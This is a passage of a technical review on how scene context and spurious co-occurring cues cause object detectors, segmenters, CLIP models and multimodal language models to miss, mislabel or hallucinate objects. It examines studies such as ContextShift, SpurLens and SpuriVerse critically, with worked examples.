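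The largest detectors no longer show a drop. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter network trained on unlabelled images. A detector built on it scored 66.4 on COCO-O and 65.6 on COCO, which gives an effective robustness of 36.8. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reached 66.5 by passing each picture through some of the network's layers more than once. Mao and colleagues had warned that a huge training set may already include paintings and cartoons, in which case COCO-O does not test the model on anything unfamiliar.

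*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that three ordinary detectors, including Faster R-CNN, had a much lower mAP on the tattoos than on the weather pictures. A measure of their uncertainty was only slightly higher on the tattoos, so it gave little warning of the errors.

A tattoo of a dog differs from a photograph of one in colour, texture and outline as well as in its surroundings. A low score on COCO-O therefore does not show how much a detector depends on context.

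### Changing an object's surroundings

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tried to change the context of COCO objects while keeping their appearance. In one set of tests, they cut a single object out of its scene, used a program to extend the background over the hole, and put the object back rotated, smaller, larger or in another place. The shrinking test used all 4,952 pictures. For the other tests, they left out pictures in which the altered object would overlap another, which left between 1,355 and 1,582 pictures for each.

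In another set of tests, the researchers kept the objects and replaced everything behind them. The new background was a plain colour, a smooth gradient, blurry noise or a photograph of a real place. To make the result look less like a collage, they trimmed and softened the edges of each object and adjusted its brightness to match the new scene.

The published collection has 131,885 images, including 24,121 unaltered copies for comparison. It excludes the pictures with real places as backgrounds, because the researchers generated those during testing.

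Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies them. YOLO26M, designed for speed, produces all its boxes in a single pass. Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE are transformers. The researchers ignored boxes with confidence below 0.25 and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object.

### Scoring how well an object fits a scene

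The photographs of real places came from Places365, which contains 1.8 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. To measure how well an object o fits a scene p, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

P(o) is the share of all photographs that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share that do both.

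Suppose 200 of 1,600 photographs show a kitchen, 200 show a refrigerator, and 100 show both. If kitchens and refrigerators were unrelated, only 25 photographs would show both, and the score would be 0. The actual number is four times as large, so the numerator is log₂ 4, or 2. P(o, p) is 1/16, which makes the denominator 4 and the score 0.5. The score would be 1 if every kitchen had a refrigerator and no other scene did, and it approaches −1 for pairs that never occur together.

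Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares by running YOLO-World, a detector that searches for objects by name, on all 1.8 million photographs. Pizza had an NPMI score of 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. When they recalculated the scores using the boxes from each of the five tested detectors, the results had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 with the original scores. NPMI measures only how often an object and a scene occur together, so it does not reflect whether the object is in an unusual position, such as a pizza on the ceiling of a pizzeria.

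### Objects missed

The next table shows how altering an object within its own scene changed the results for that object, averaged over the five detectors.

| Change | Objects missed | False boxes | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
| Shrunk | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Enlarged | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
| Moved | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |

In *ContextShift*, the results for misses among moved objects average +16.4% across the five detectors, ranging from −0.2% to +40.7%. The paper's summary table gives the average as −16.4%, which is a sign error.

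Context accounts for only part of the effect of shrinking and rotation. A smaller object shows less detail, and an upside-down chair looks unlike most chairs in the training pictures. Moving an object changes its appearance least and caused far fewer extra misses.

The detectors could still find most objects when an artificial background replaced the scene. Plain colours increased misses by 13.3% on average, gradients by 19.6% and noise by 32.4%. YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects on plain colours than in the original scenes.

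For the main test of real places, the researchers took 1,079 pictures with one labelled object each and pasted each object onto 30 scenes, from badly matched to well matched. They also ran a test on all 4,952 pictures, most of which contain several objects, and scored one randomly chosen object in each. The table's last column gives the results of that second test, and the other columns cover pictures with one object.

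| Detector | Objects missed | False boxes | All boxes | Average precision | Objects missed, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | −19% | +27% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | −13% | +57% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | −11% | +72% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | −22% | +51% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | −7% | +24% |

The percentage increases in misses are large partly because detectors miss few objects in simple pictures. If YOLO26M missed 5 of every 100 objects on their original backgrounds, a 159% increase would raise this to 13, and the detector would find 87 objects instead of 95. This 8% fall would be close to the 7% fall in average precision. The percentage increases are probably smaller in fuller pictures because detectors already miss more of the objects there.

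Zlotnikov and colleagues also treat the 31% to 44% drop in the number of boxes as a sign that detectors overlook objects, but this is weaker evidence. In every detector, false boxes fell by a larger percentage than all boxes, so correct boxes must have fallen by a smaller one. Ordinary COCO scenes contain many things that can lead to false boxes, whereas the researchers chose only new scenes without detectable objects. When they repeated the test with scenes graded by how often the object occurs in them, instead of by NPMI, three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original backgrounds but still drew 32% to 38% fewer boxes.

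ContextShift uses empty scenes, so nothing in the new scene covers the object, touches it or resembles it enough to be confused with it. The test isolates the effect of context but does not measure the effect of crowding, and a detector above a sorting belt has to handle both.

In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) report a milder effect. They placed all the objects from each COCO picture, in their original positions, on photographs of volcanoes, canyons, glaciers, snowy mountains or deserts. The mAP of a standard detector fell only from 38.2 to 37.5. A version with a modified attention mechanism, which suppresses less relevant parts of the image, scored 38.6 on both the original and altered pictures. The objects kept their neighbours, which could still act as cues. The bare landscapes may also have led to fewer false boxes, which raises mAP and can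 hide an increase in missed objects.

### No box, or a box with low confidence

A detector can draw a suitable box around an object but still miss it because the box's confidence is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold could recover such an object, but it won't help if there is no suitable box.

To distinguish the two cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues defined a candidate as any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object and a confidence of at least 0.01. They measured how many objects had a candidate on each background, original and new. For objects with a candidate on both, they also compared the confidence of the best candidate on each. The table groups the results by how well the new scene matched the object.

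| NPMI of object and new scene | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the worst-matched scenes, over a fifth of the objects that had a candidate lost it, while confidence in the remaining candidates fell only slightly. Lowering the threshold recovered some missed objects, but a substantial share were still missed with the threshold near zero. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this prediction suppression.

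These counts describe the detector's final output, so they don't show where inside the detector an object was lost. Faster R-CNN, for example, may propose the right region and then reject it as background. The pattern is also less general than *ContextShift* suggests, because with rotation and plain backgrounds, confidence fell about as much as the number of objects with a candidate. Rotation reduced the number of objects with a candidate by 1.6% and confidence by 1.4%, and plain backgrounds reduced them by 2.8% and 3.0%.

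### Why well-matched scenes were not the best

All five detectors did best when object and scene occurred together about as often as chance would predict, and worse when they occurred together much more or much less often. The drop in the most closely matched scenes is unexpected if familiar surroundings help a detector.

Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute the poor results in badly matched scenes to a lack of supporting cues. For well-matched scenes, they suggest that detectors have learned a narrow range of lighting, scale and arrangement, and that a pasted object falls outside it. A car pasted onto a street, for example, may be too large for its position or in the wrong lane. In a scene with no particular link to cars, the detector has learned no such range and relies more on the car itself.

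To check that pasting was not the cause, the researchers also examined unaltered COCO pictures. They used a classifier trained on Places365 to name the scene in each picture, then calculated an NPMI score for how well each of 36,335 objects matched its scene. They divided the objects into five equal groups by score. Compared with the middle group, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-matched group and 8% to 23% more in the best-matched group. Average precision was 23% to 35% lower in the worst-matched group and 6% to 14% lower in the best-matched group.

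The same pattern appears in real photographs, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the result. But this does not confirm the account of narrow expectations, because the groups contain different objects and a well-matched scene may be more crowded. Books in a library stand in tight rows, and cups in a bar hide one another, so a detector could miss many of them because of crowding alone.

Two further checks support the link with context. The drop at low compatibility remained under five ways of blending the object into the scene, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing. When the researchers replaced NPMI with a score based only on the spelling of the object's and scene's names, misses still rose but no longer varied with the score. Changing the background therefore increases misses in itself, and the size of the increase depends on the scene.

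### Training on altered pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training pictures plus about 11,000 altered ones. They trained each version of the model on one kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds or rotated objects. On 990 unaltered test pictures, all the versions missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a model retrained on COCO alone.

The figure listed as average precision in the published table rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904. It looks like the share of objects found, with one scored object per picture, because in every row it and the number of misses per picture add up to exactly 1. Unlike average precision, this share would not fall if the model drew more false boxes. The retrained models drew 22% to 36% more boxes, and the table does not show how many were wrong, so some of the gain may come from drawing boxes more readily.

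Training on altered pictures helped most when the test pictures were altered in the same way. Training on rotated objects raised performance on rotated objects from 59% to 82% of the level on unaltered pictures, and training on shrunken objects raised it from 82% to 94% for shrunken ones. Training on new backgrounds raised performance on new backgrounds only from 35% to 39%. The new-background figures are far below YOLO26M's result in the main test, so the two tests probably calculate the score differently.

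*ContextShift* also reports that training on new backgrounds produced a gain of 11.3 percentage points on other alterations. But the retrained model's average covers four alterations, while the baseline's covers those four plus the new backgrounds, where the baseline did worst. On the same four alterations, the retrained model averages 88.0% and the baseline 87.2%, a gain of 0.8 points.

### The right outline with the wrong label

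ContextShift's detectors mostly lost objects. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, describe a different failure in segmenters, which may mark the outline of a dog accurately but label it a cat. They call this a label flip. They divide the pixels that truly belong to an object into three shares:

- correct pixels, which have the right label
- flipped pixels, which have the label of the other kind of object
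- missed pixels, which the segmenter labelled as background

If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the segmenter labels 870 of them dog, 100 cat and 30 background, then 87% of the dog is labeled correctly, 10% is misnamed and 3% is missed. The IoU score for dogs would be the same if all 130 wrong pixels were labeled background, so it does not distinguish a misnamed dog from a partly missed one.

The researchers tested this on birds pasted onto land or water, as in Waterbirds, and on COCO photographs of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. They trained each network on two sets of equal size. In the balanced set (a correlation of 0.5 in the paper's terms), both kinds of animal appeared equally often in both settings. In the skewed set, with a correlation of 0.95, most birds were on their usual background, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The test pictures were always balanced.

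The table gives the results of ordinary training with two feature extractors, ResNet-50 and the transformer MiT-B2.

| Pictures and network | Flipped, balanced | Flipped, skewed | Missed, balanced | Missed, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 5.7% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 8.3% |

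The skewed training set raised flips far more than misses on the birds. The result for cats and dogs is less clear. Flips rose with ordinary training, but the better network still missed more than twice as many pixels as it flipped. Achara and colleagues also tried three other training methods, giving eight combinations of network and method for cats and dogs. Flips rose in six and fell in two, so the paper's claim of a consistent increase is too strong for these animals. The cat and dog test set contained only 500 photographs, and differences of a point or two may be chance.

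The other three training methods had little effect: adding a loss term that rewards overlap, Group DRO, and mixing pieces of other pictures into the background. The next table shows the share of flipped pixels after training on the skewed sets.

| Pictures and network | Ordinary | Overlap term | Group DRO | Mixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 12.6% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
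| Birds, MiT-B2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

All three methods increased flips for MiT-B2 on cats and dogs. In every row, ordinary training on the balanced set gave fewer flips than any method did on the skewed set. For cats and dogs, switching from ResNet-50 to MiT-B2 helped more than any of the training methods.

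Achara and colleagues then covered parts of the test pictures with a flat average colour to find the source of the flips. Skewed training affected flips most when they covered the object, because the networks had to choose a label from the surroundings. Networks trained on the skewed bird pictures could still locate the covered bird, with an IoU of at least about 0.80. Achara and colleagues take this to mean that the background alone is enough to locate a bird, but the flat patch has the outline of a bird, which would also reveal its position.

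When the researchers covered the background instead, networks trained on skewed data still flipped somewhat more pixels than networks trained on balanced data, with the largest gap on birds. Part of the damage is therefore in how the network represents the animal itself, and removing a misleading background at test time would not repair it.

### Flagging likely flips

Flipped pixels are easy to count when the right labels are known, but a system in use has no such labels. Achara and colleagues therefore propose a score that they calculate from the network's own probabilities. For each pixel, they set aside the probability of background and rescale the other two, p₁ and p₂, so that they add up to 1. The risk at that pixel is the entropy

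r = −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂

and the score of a picture is the average of r over all the pixels that the network labelled as an animal.

Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.60 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.20 for background. Rescaling the dog and cat probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the risk is then 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. If the rescaled values were 0.98 and 0.02, the risk would be 0.14.

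The researchers sorted the test pictures by this score into ten equal groups. There were almost no flips in the lowest-scoring groups, but the number rose sharply in the highest. After skewed training, flips also appeared in lower-scoring groups. An operator could have a person check the riskiest pictures, but this would miss flips the network is confident about.

The score also leaves out missed objects, because it averages only over pixels that the network labelled as an animal. A dog labelled entirely as background has no effect on the score, which limits its use for detecting the kind of failure that ContextShift found. The small rise in uncertainty on COCO-O suggests that entropy may be a poorer warning when the objects themselves look unfamiliar.

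### Why one study found missing objects and the other wrong names

The two studies used context in different ways. Skewed training data led the bird segmenters to associate water with waterbirds. When a landbird appears on water, the background favors one wrong answer, and the network has only two kinds of bird to choose from. In ContextShift, a new scene may give little support to the object's true class, but it doesn't favor any one of the other 79 classes. The detector then has weak evidence for every class and is more likely to return no box.

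The training pictures probably matter too. Every picture in the bird dataset contained a bird, and every picture in the cat-and-dog dataset contained one of the two animals, so a network could learn to predict an animal somewhere in every picture. A COCO detector learns from pictures that contain any mixture of 80 categories, along with large areas where it should detect nothing.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. A box with the wrong label counts as both a miss and a false box, so Zlotnikov and colleagues take the drop in false boxes as evidence that misnaming was not the main problem. But the empty backgrounds also removed many other sources of false boxes, which could hide an increase in wrong names. Their count of candidates is better evidence that boxes disappeared, at least in badly matched scenes.

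The type of model alone does not determine the kind of error. The segmenters often missed parts of cats and dogs, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' detector sometimes overlooked the elephant and sometimes called it a chair. Sorting ContextShift's results into correct, flipped and missed objects would make the two studies easier to compare. It would also help engineers choose a remedy, since a second classifier could check the label on a box but could not help where the detector drew no box.

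## Multimodal models: objects reported because their usual companions are present

In ContextShift, detectors mostly missed objects in unfamiliar surroundings. A multimodal model, which takes both images and text, can also make the opposite error and report an absent object because the things that usually accompany it are present. Researchers call this object hallucination. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaVA, an open multimodal model that reported a bird in a picture containing only a bird feeder.

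When someone asks a multimodal model "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", a vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. Qwen2-VL, for example, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and then merges them in groups of four. A language model takes these lists and the question and computes the probability of each possible next word. It answers "yes" if that word is the most probable. A kerb or a storm drain can also raise the probability of "yes", because nothing in this procedure requires the evidence to come from the hydrant itself.

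Training on more pictures adds exceptions but doesn't remove the correlation between hydrants and roads, because most hydrants in pictures on the web also stand beside roads. Multimodal models learn from as many as billions of pictures with text, which show hydrants in far more settings than any hand-labelled set. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that their training also doesn't aim at the labels of one particular task. Both were reasons to expect these models to rely on such correlations less than a classifier trained on Waterbirds does.

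POPE, a standard test of object hallucination, has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. In its hardest version, described in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects shown. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) selects such absent objects by pointwise mutual information, the measure also used for ContextShift's scores. These questions can show that a model reports objects that aren't there, but testing whether a particular companion object causes the error requires a comparison with pictures that lack that companion.

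### Ranking photographs by a cue

Hosseini and colleagues built SpurLens to make this comparison for many objects and cues. For each target object, it works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target. Further questions to GPT-4 exclude parts of the target and things that almost always accompany it.
2. OWLv2, a detector that searches for objects by name, scores every photograph for each cue. SpurLens ranks the photographs by this score.
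3. The multimodal model answers three versions of a yes/no question about the target, for the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.
4. SpurLens computes the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two ends and keeps the cue with the largest difference.

The researchers looked for missed objects only in photographs that contain the target, and for invented objects only in photographs that don't. They used the datasets' labels to tell which photographs contain the target, because a detector might depend on the same cues as the model. They also checked the rankings by hand and discarded cues that the detector had handled badly. For example, GPT-4 had suggested "liana", a kind of vine, as a cue for howler monkeys, but the detector, OWLv2, treated the word as a woman's name and marked the women in the photographs.

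The researchers tested four models from 2024: Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the results on COCO photographs, averaged over classes. "Invented" is how often the model answered "yes" when the photograph did not contain the object.

| Model | Found, cue present | Found, cue absent | Invented, cue present | Invented, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
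| Qwen2-VL | 94.5% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.8% | 82.0% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.3% | 81.5% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 69.7% | 9.8% | 1.1% |

When the cue was present, the models reported absent objects five to nine times as often on COCO and 13 to 19 times as often on 100 ImageNet classes. The paper's headline figure of more than tenfold therefore holds for ImageNet but not for COCO. As in ContextShift, the ratios look large because the starting rates are low. GPT-4o-mini's rate on ImageNet, for example, rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

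Keeping only the cue with the largest difference also exaggerates the effect. To measure this, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest difference in objects found. On COCO, this difference averaged 8.4 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 12.9 to 17.9 for SpurLens, so much of the reported gap could arise by chance. For Qwen2-VL on ImageNet, the gap was 5.9 points with SpurLens and 5.0 with random rankings.

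A simpler test for reports of absent objects avoids this problem because it doesn't search for the worst cue. COCO sorts its categories into broader groups, such as kitchen items and vehicles. The researchers asked about each object in photographs of other things from the same group, and in photographs from different groups. All four models reported absent objects three to five times as often in the related photographs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 2.6% of the related photographs and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

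### Replacing the companion

Photographs with and without a cue also differ in other ways, as do photographs of wild ducks on land and on water. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used an image generator to edit 757 COCO photographs, replacing one object in each with something that rarely appears alongside the remaining objects. For example, a bear might replace a skier. They then asked models about an object still in the picture, such as the skis, and about absent objects that often appear with the removed one.

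Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model from 2025, wrongly reported 24.8% of the absent objects before the companion was replaced and 14.6% after. The companion therefore caused some of the false reports, but most remained without it. LLaVA-OneVision-7B hardly changed, going from 5.2% to 5.0%.

Both models' accuracy on the objects that were still there also fell, from 91.0% to 85.6% for Kimi-VL and from 82.8% to 79.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. This is weaker evidence that the models rely on companions, because the image generator may have damaged neighbouring objects. Such damage would not readily explain why Kimi-VL reported fewer absent objects.

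### Whether the bias comes from the vision encoder

Hosseini and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL's vision encoder without the language model. They averaged the encoder's output over all the patches of a photograph into one list of 3,584 numbers. For each of the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, they trained a logistic regression to recognise it from these lists. The share of objects these regressions recognised was about 6 percentage points lower in the photographs with the weakest cues than in those with the strongest. The complete model had almost the same gap, and the researchers conclude that the encoder is largely responsible for the gap.

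The experiment shows that the encoder passes on information about the surroundings and that a simple classifier can come to depend on it. The similar size of the gaps is weaker evidence, because averaging over all patches mixes the object with its background, and the classifier learned from photographs in which the two were correlated. The classifier's gap also shrank with more training photographs, so the match depends partly on the choice of training set.

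The language model may add a bias of its own, since some models reported the object even when the researchers showed them a completely black picture, which has no visual cues. Qwen2-VL did so about 6% of the time and Llama-3.2 between 4% and 5%, while LLaVA-v1.6 never did.

In another test, they deleted the patches covering the object before the encoder processed the picture. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 33.6% of COCO photographs with a strong cue and 14.9% of those without one. Both rates are far above those for ordinary photographs, perhaps because the models were never trained on pictures with missing patches.

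### What prompting changed

If the bias came only from how the model interprets a question, better instructions might remove it. Hosseini and colleagues compared a single question with three alternatives: a majority vote over three wordings, a warning about misleading backgrounds, and a request to describe the picture before answering. In each cell, the first number is the share of objects found when cues were weak, and the second is the share falsely reported when cues were present.

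| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 91.9% / 9.5% | 84.7% / 11.0% | 85.2% / 12.5% |
| Majority vote | 92.4% / 8.6% | 87.0% / 7.5% | 86.4% / 11.0% |
| Warning | 89.3% / 16.4% | 87.0% / 15.1% | 91.2% / 24.6% |
| Description first | 82.3% / 4.0% | 84.4% / 7.6% | 72.0% / 5.6% |

The warning made all three models report more objects that were not there. Asking for a description first reduced these false reports, but Qwen2-VL and LLaVA then missed many more real objects, probably because a short description leaves out small or unusual things. The majority vote reduced both kinds of error for every model, though only slightly in most cases.

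### Collecting cues from a model's own errors

SpurLens can test only the cues that GPT-4 suggests. Yang, Lee and colleagues started from actual errors instead. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing collections of questions about pictures, and it answered 11,225 of them wrongly. They then narrowed these down:

- GPT-4o judged that a spurious cue could explain 1,717 of the errors and suggested what the cue was.
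- People reviewed these and accepted 194.
- For each of the 194, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
- The researchers kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

The SpuriVerse benchmark covers 124 types of spurious correlation. In one example, an open umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining although the sun is visible. For each type, the benchmark contains the original question and ten more about synthetic pictures with the same cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. Only 33.1% of the types involve objects that usually occur together, such as ski poles that lead a model to mistake a walker for a skier. In another 37.1%, the model responds to the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the one in the question.

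Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2023 and spring 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two versions each of Qwen-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA. The models scored between 17.3% and 35.0% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would score 40.7%. They scored between 68.4% and 85.1% on ordinary questions from the same collections. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored highest on the original questions, although the paper's abstract attributes the highest score to closed models.

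The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-4o had already answered all 124 incorrectly, so its 17.3% mostly measures how much its answers vary between runs. The questions were not chosen for the other 14 models' errors, but those models also scored below chance, so the same cues must often mislead different models. On the synthetic pictures, o4-mini did best with 50.5%.

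Instructions helped more here than in the SpurLens tests. When the researchers told GPT-4o to name possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25.0%.

### Training on some cues and testing on others

The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to resist cues in general. They trained two models on questions about some of the 124 types and tested them on held-out types. The table gives accuracy on the held-out original questions and on ordinary questions.

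| Training questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, held-back types | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, held-back types | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original, with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic, with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

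Training on synthetic pictures with cues more than doubled Qwen2.5-VL's score on types it was not trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of that loss but erased about a third of the gain.

Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that their ordinary performance had depended on shortcuts. A less favourable explanation is that the models learned to reject the most obvious answer, because the cue suggests a wrong answer in every training question that contains a cue. This would help on the held-back types but hurt performance on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the models on pictures in which the cue suggests the correct answer would distinguish the two explanations.

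*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to preserve a model's answers on pictures that contain an object without the cue that usually accompanies it, and to remove what the model has learned from pictures that contain the cue without the object.

### Changing the background and the object separately

CLIP lets researchers study the visual side alone. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a swan", has the list most similar to the picture's. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 such models, from OpenAI's original CLIP of 2021 to Google's SigLIP2 of 2025.

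Their dataset, COVAR, starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen, which gave 33,000 pictures. The researchers then made 11 altered versions of each, for example with the object smaller, upside down or seen from another angle. The complete set has 396,000 pictures.

To check whether the background caused a wrong answer on such a picture, the researchers grouped the picture's patches into regions with similar content, blocked one region at a time, and measured how much the picture's similarity to the chosen class fell. They attributed an error to the background when the regions that caused the largest drops lay outside the object. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns give the share of errors attributed to the background.

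| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, object also smaller | Background errors, new background | Background errors, object also smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, WebLI | 64.9% | 36.4% | 20.3% | 39.3% |
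| ViT-H/14, DFN | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background's share of the errors and increased the total number of errors. For the ViT-H/14 model, background errors rose from about 6% of all pictures to about 18%. ImageNet classifiers also relied more on the background when objects were small. Turning the object upside down or changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy but hardly changed the background's share of the errors.

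The two DataComp models were trained on the same data but use different patch sizes, 16 and 32 pixels. The model with 32-pixel patches made far more background errors, perhaps because most of the patches that cover a small object then also include its surroundings.

Nearly every model made more errors by confusing similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, than by relying on the background, until the object shrank. On CounterAnimal, the collection of animals on common and rare backgrounds that Janouskova and colleagues used, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with rare ones. By Agarwal and colleagues' count, background errors explain little more than 1 point of the 14.5-point difference. The rest came from differences in pose, size and viewpoint, among other things. However, the count depends on how accurately their method locates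 the important regions, and the editing model may have altered some of COVAR's objects along with their backgrounds.

### Larger models and larger training sets

The ViT-H/14 model in the table is much larger than the others and also the most accurate, but COVAR can't separate the effect of size from that of training data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further for the tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a larger model or training set always scored higher and 0 would mean that there was no relationship.

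| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training set size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but not at classifying cars when the background and the second object were both misleading. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 on the worst group of UrbanCars. Accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the loss was not consistent. Individual changes could be very large, as when one SigLIP2 model scored 82.4% and the next size up scored 34.4%.

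Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points. Models trained on a selected set, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unselected set of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two groups contain different types of model, so selection may not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison is between CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, a filtered version of the same source. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although filtering raised the ImageNet average from 54.0% to 77.3%. Better data therefore doesn't reliably protect models against two misleading cues at once.

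### Models released in 2026 and scenes with many objects

SpurLens, SpuriVerse and COVAR tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show how current models perform. The newest model with a published score on a similar test is Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of two objects that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked models about the missing one. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 answered 48.0% of these questions correctly, and the 9-billion-parameter version answered 43.2% correctly. The older Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher, at 64.5%.

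These figures can't be compared with the hallucination rates from SpurLens, because many of ReactBench's questions are misleading. One asks what the wheels are made of, and another asks whether there are wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 57.8% on direct questions and 31.6% on questions that offered an absurd alternative.

Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. It lowered the larger Qwen3.5's score on erased objects to 46.4% and raised the smaller one's to 47.4%. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Reasoning models hallucinated about five times as many objects in steps where they moved from one association to the next as in ordinary steps, and these hallucinations tended to carry over into the final answer.

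*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and older open models. Each of its 124 computer-generated scenes contains an unexpected object and lacks an expected one. It also pressured the models, for example by stating with growing certainty that an object in the picture was not there. Larger models were better at recognising objects in close-up, but not consistently better at resisting this pressure. A model that gives in may just be agreeing with the user, so the result is weak evidence about learned links between objects. Newer versions have since replaced all three closed models.

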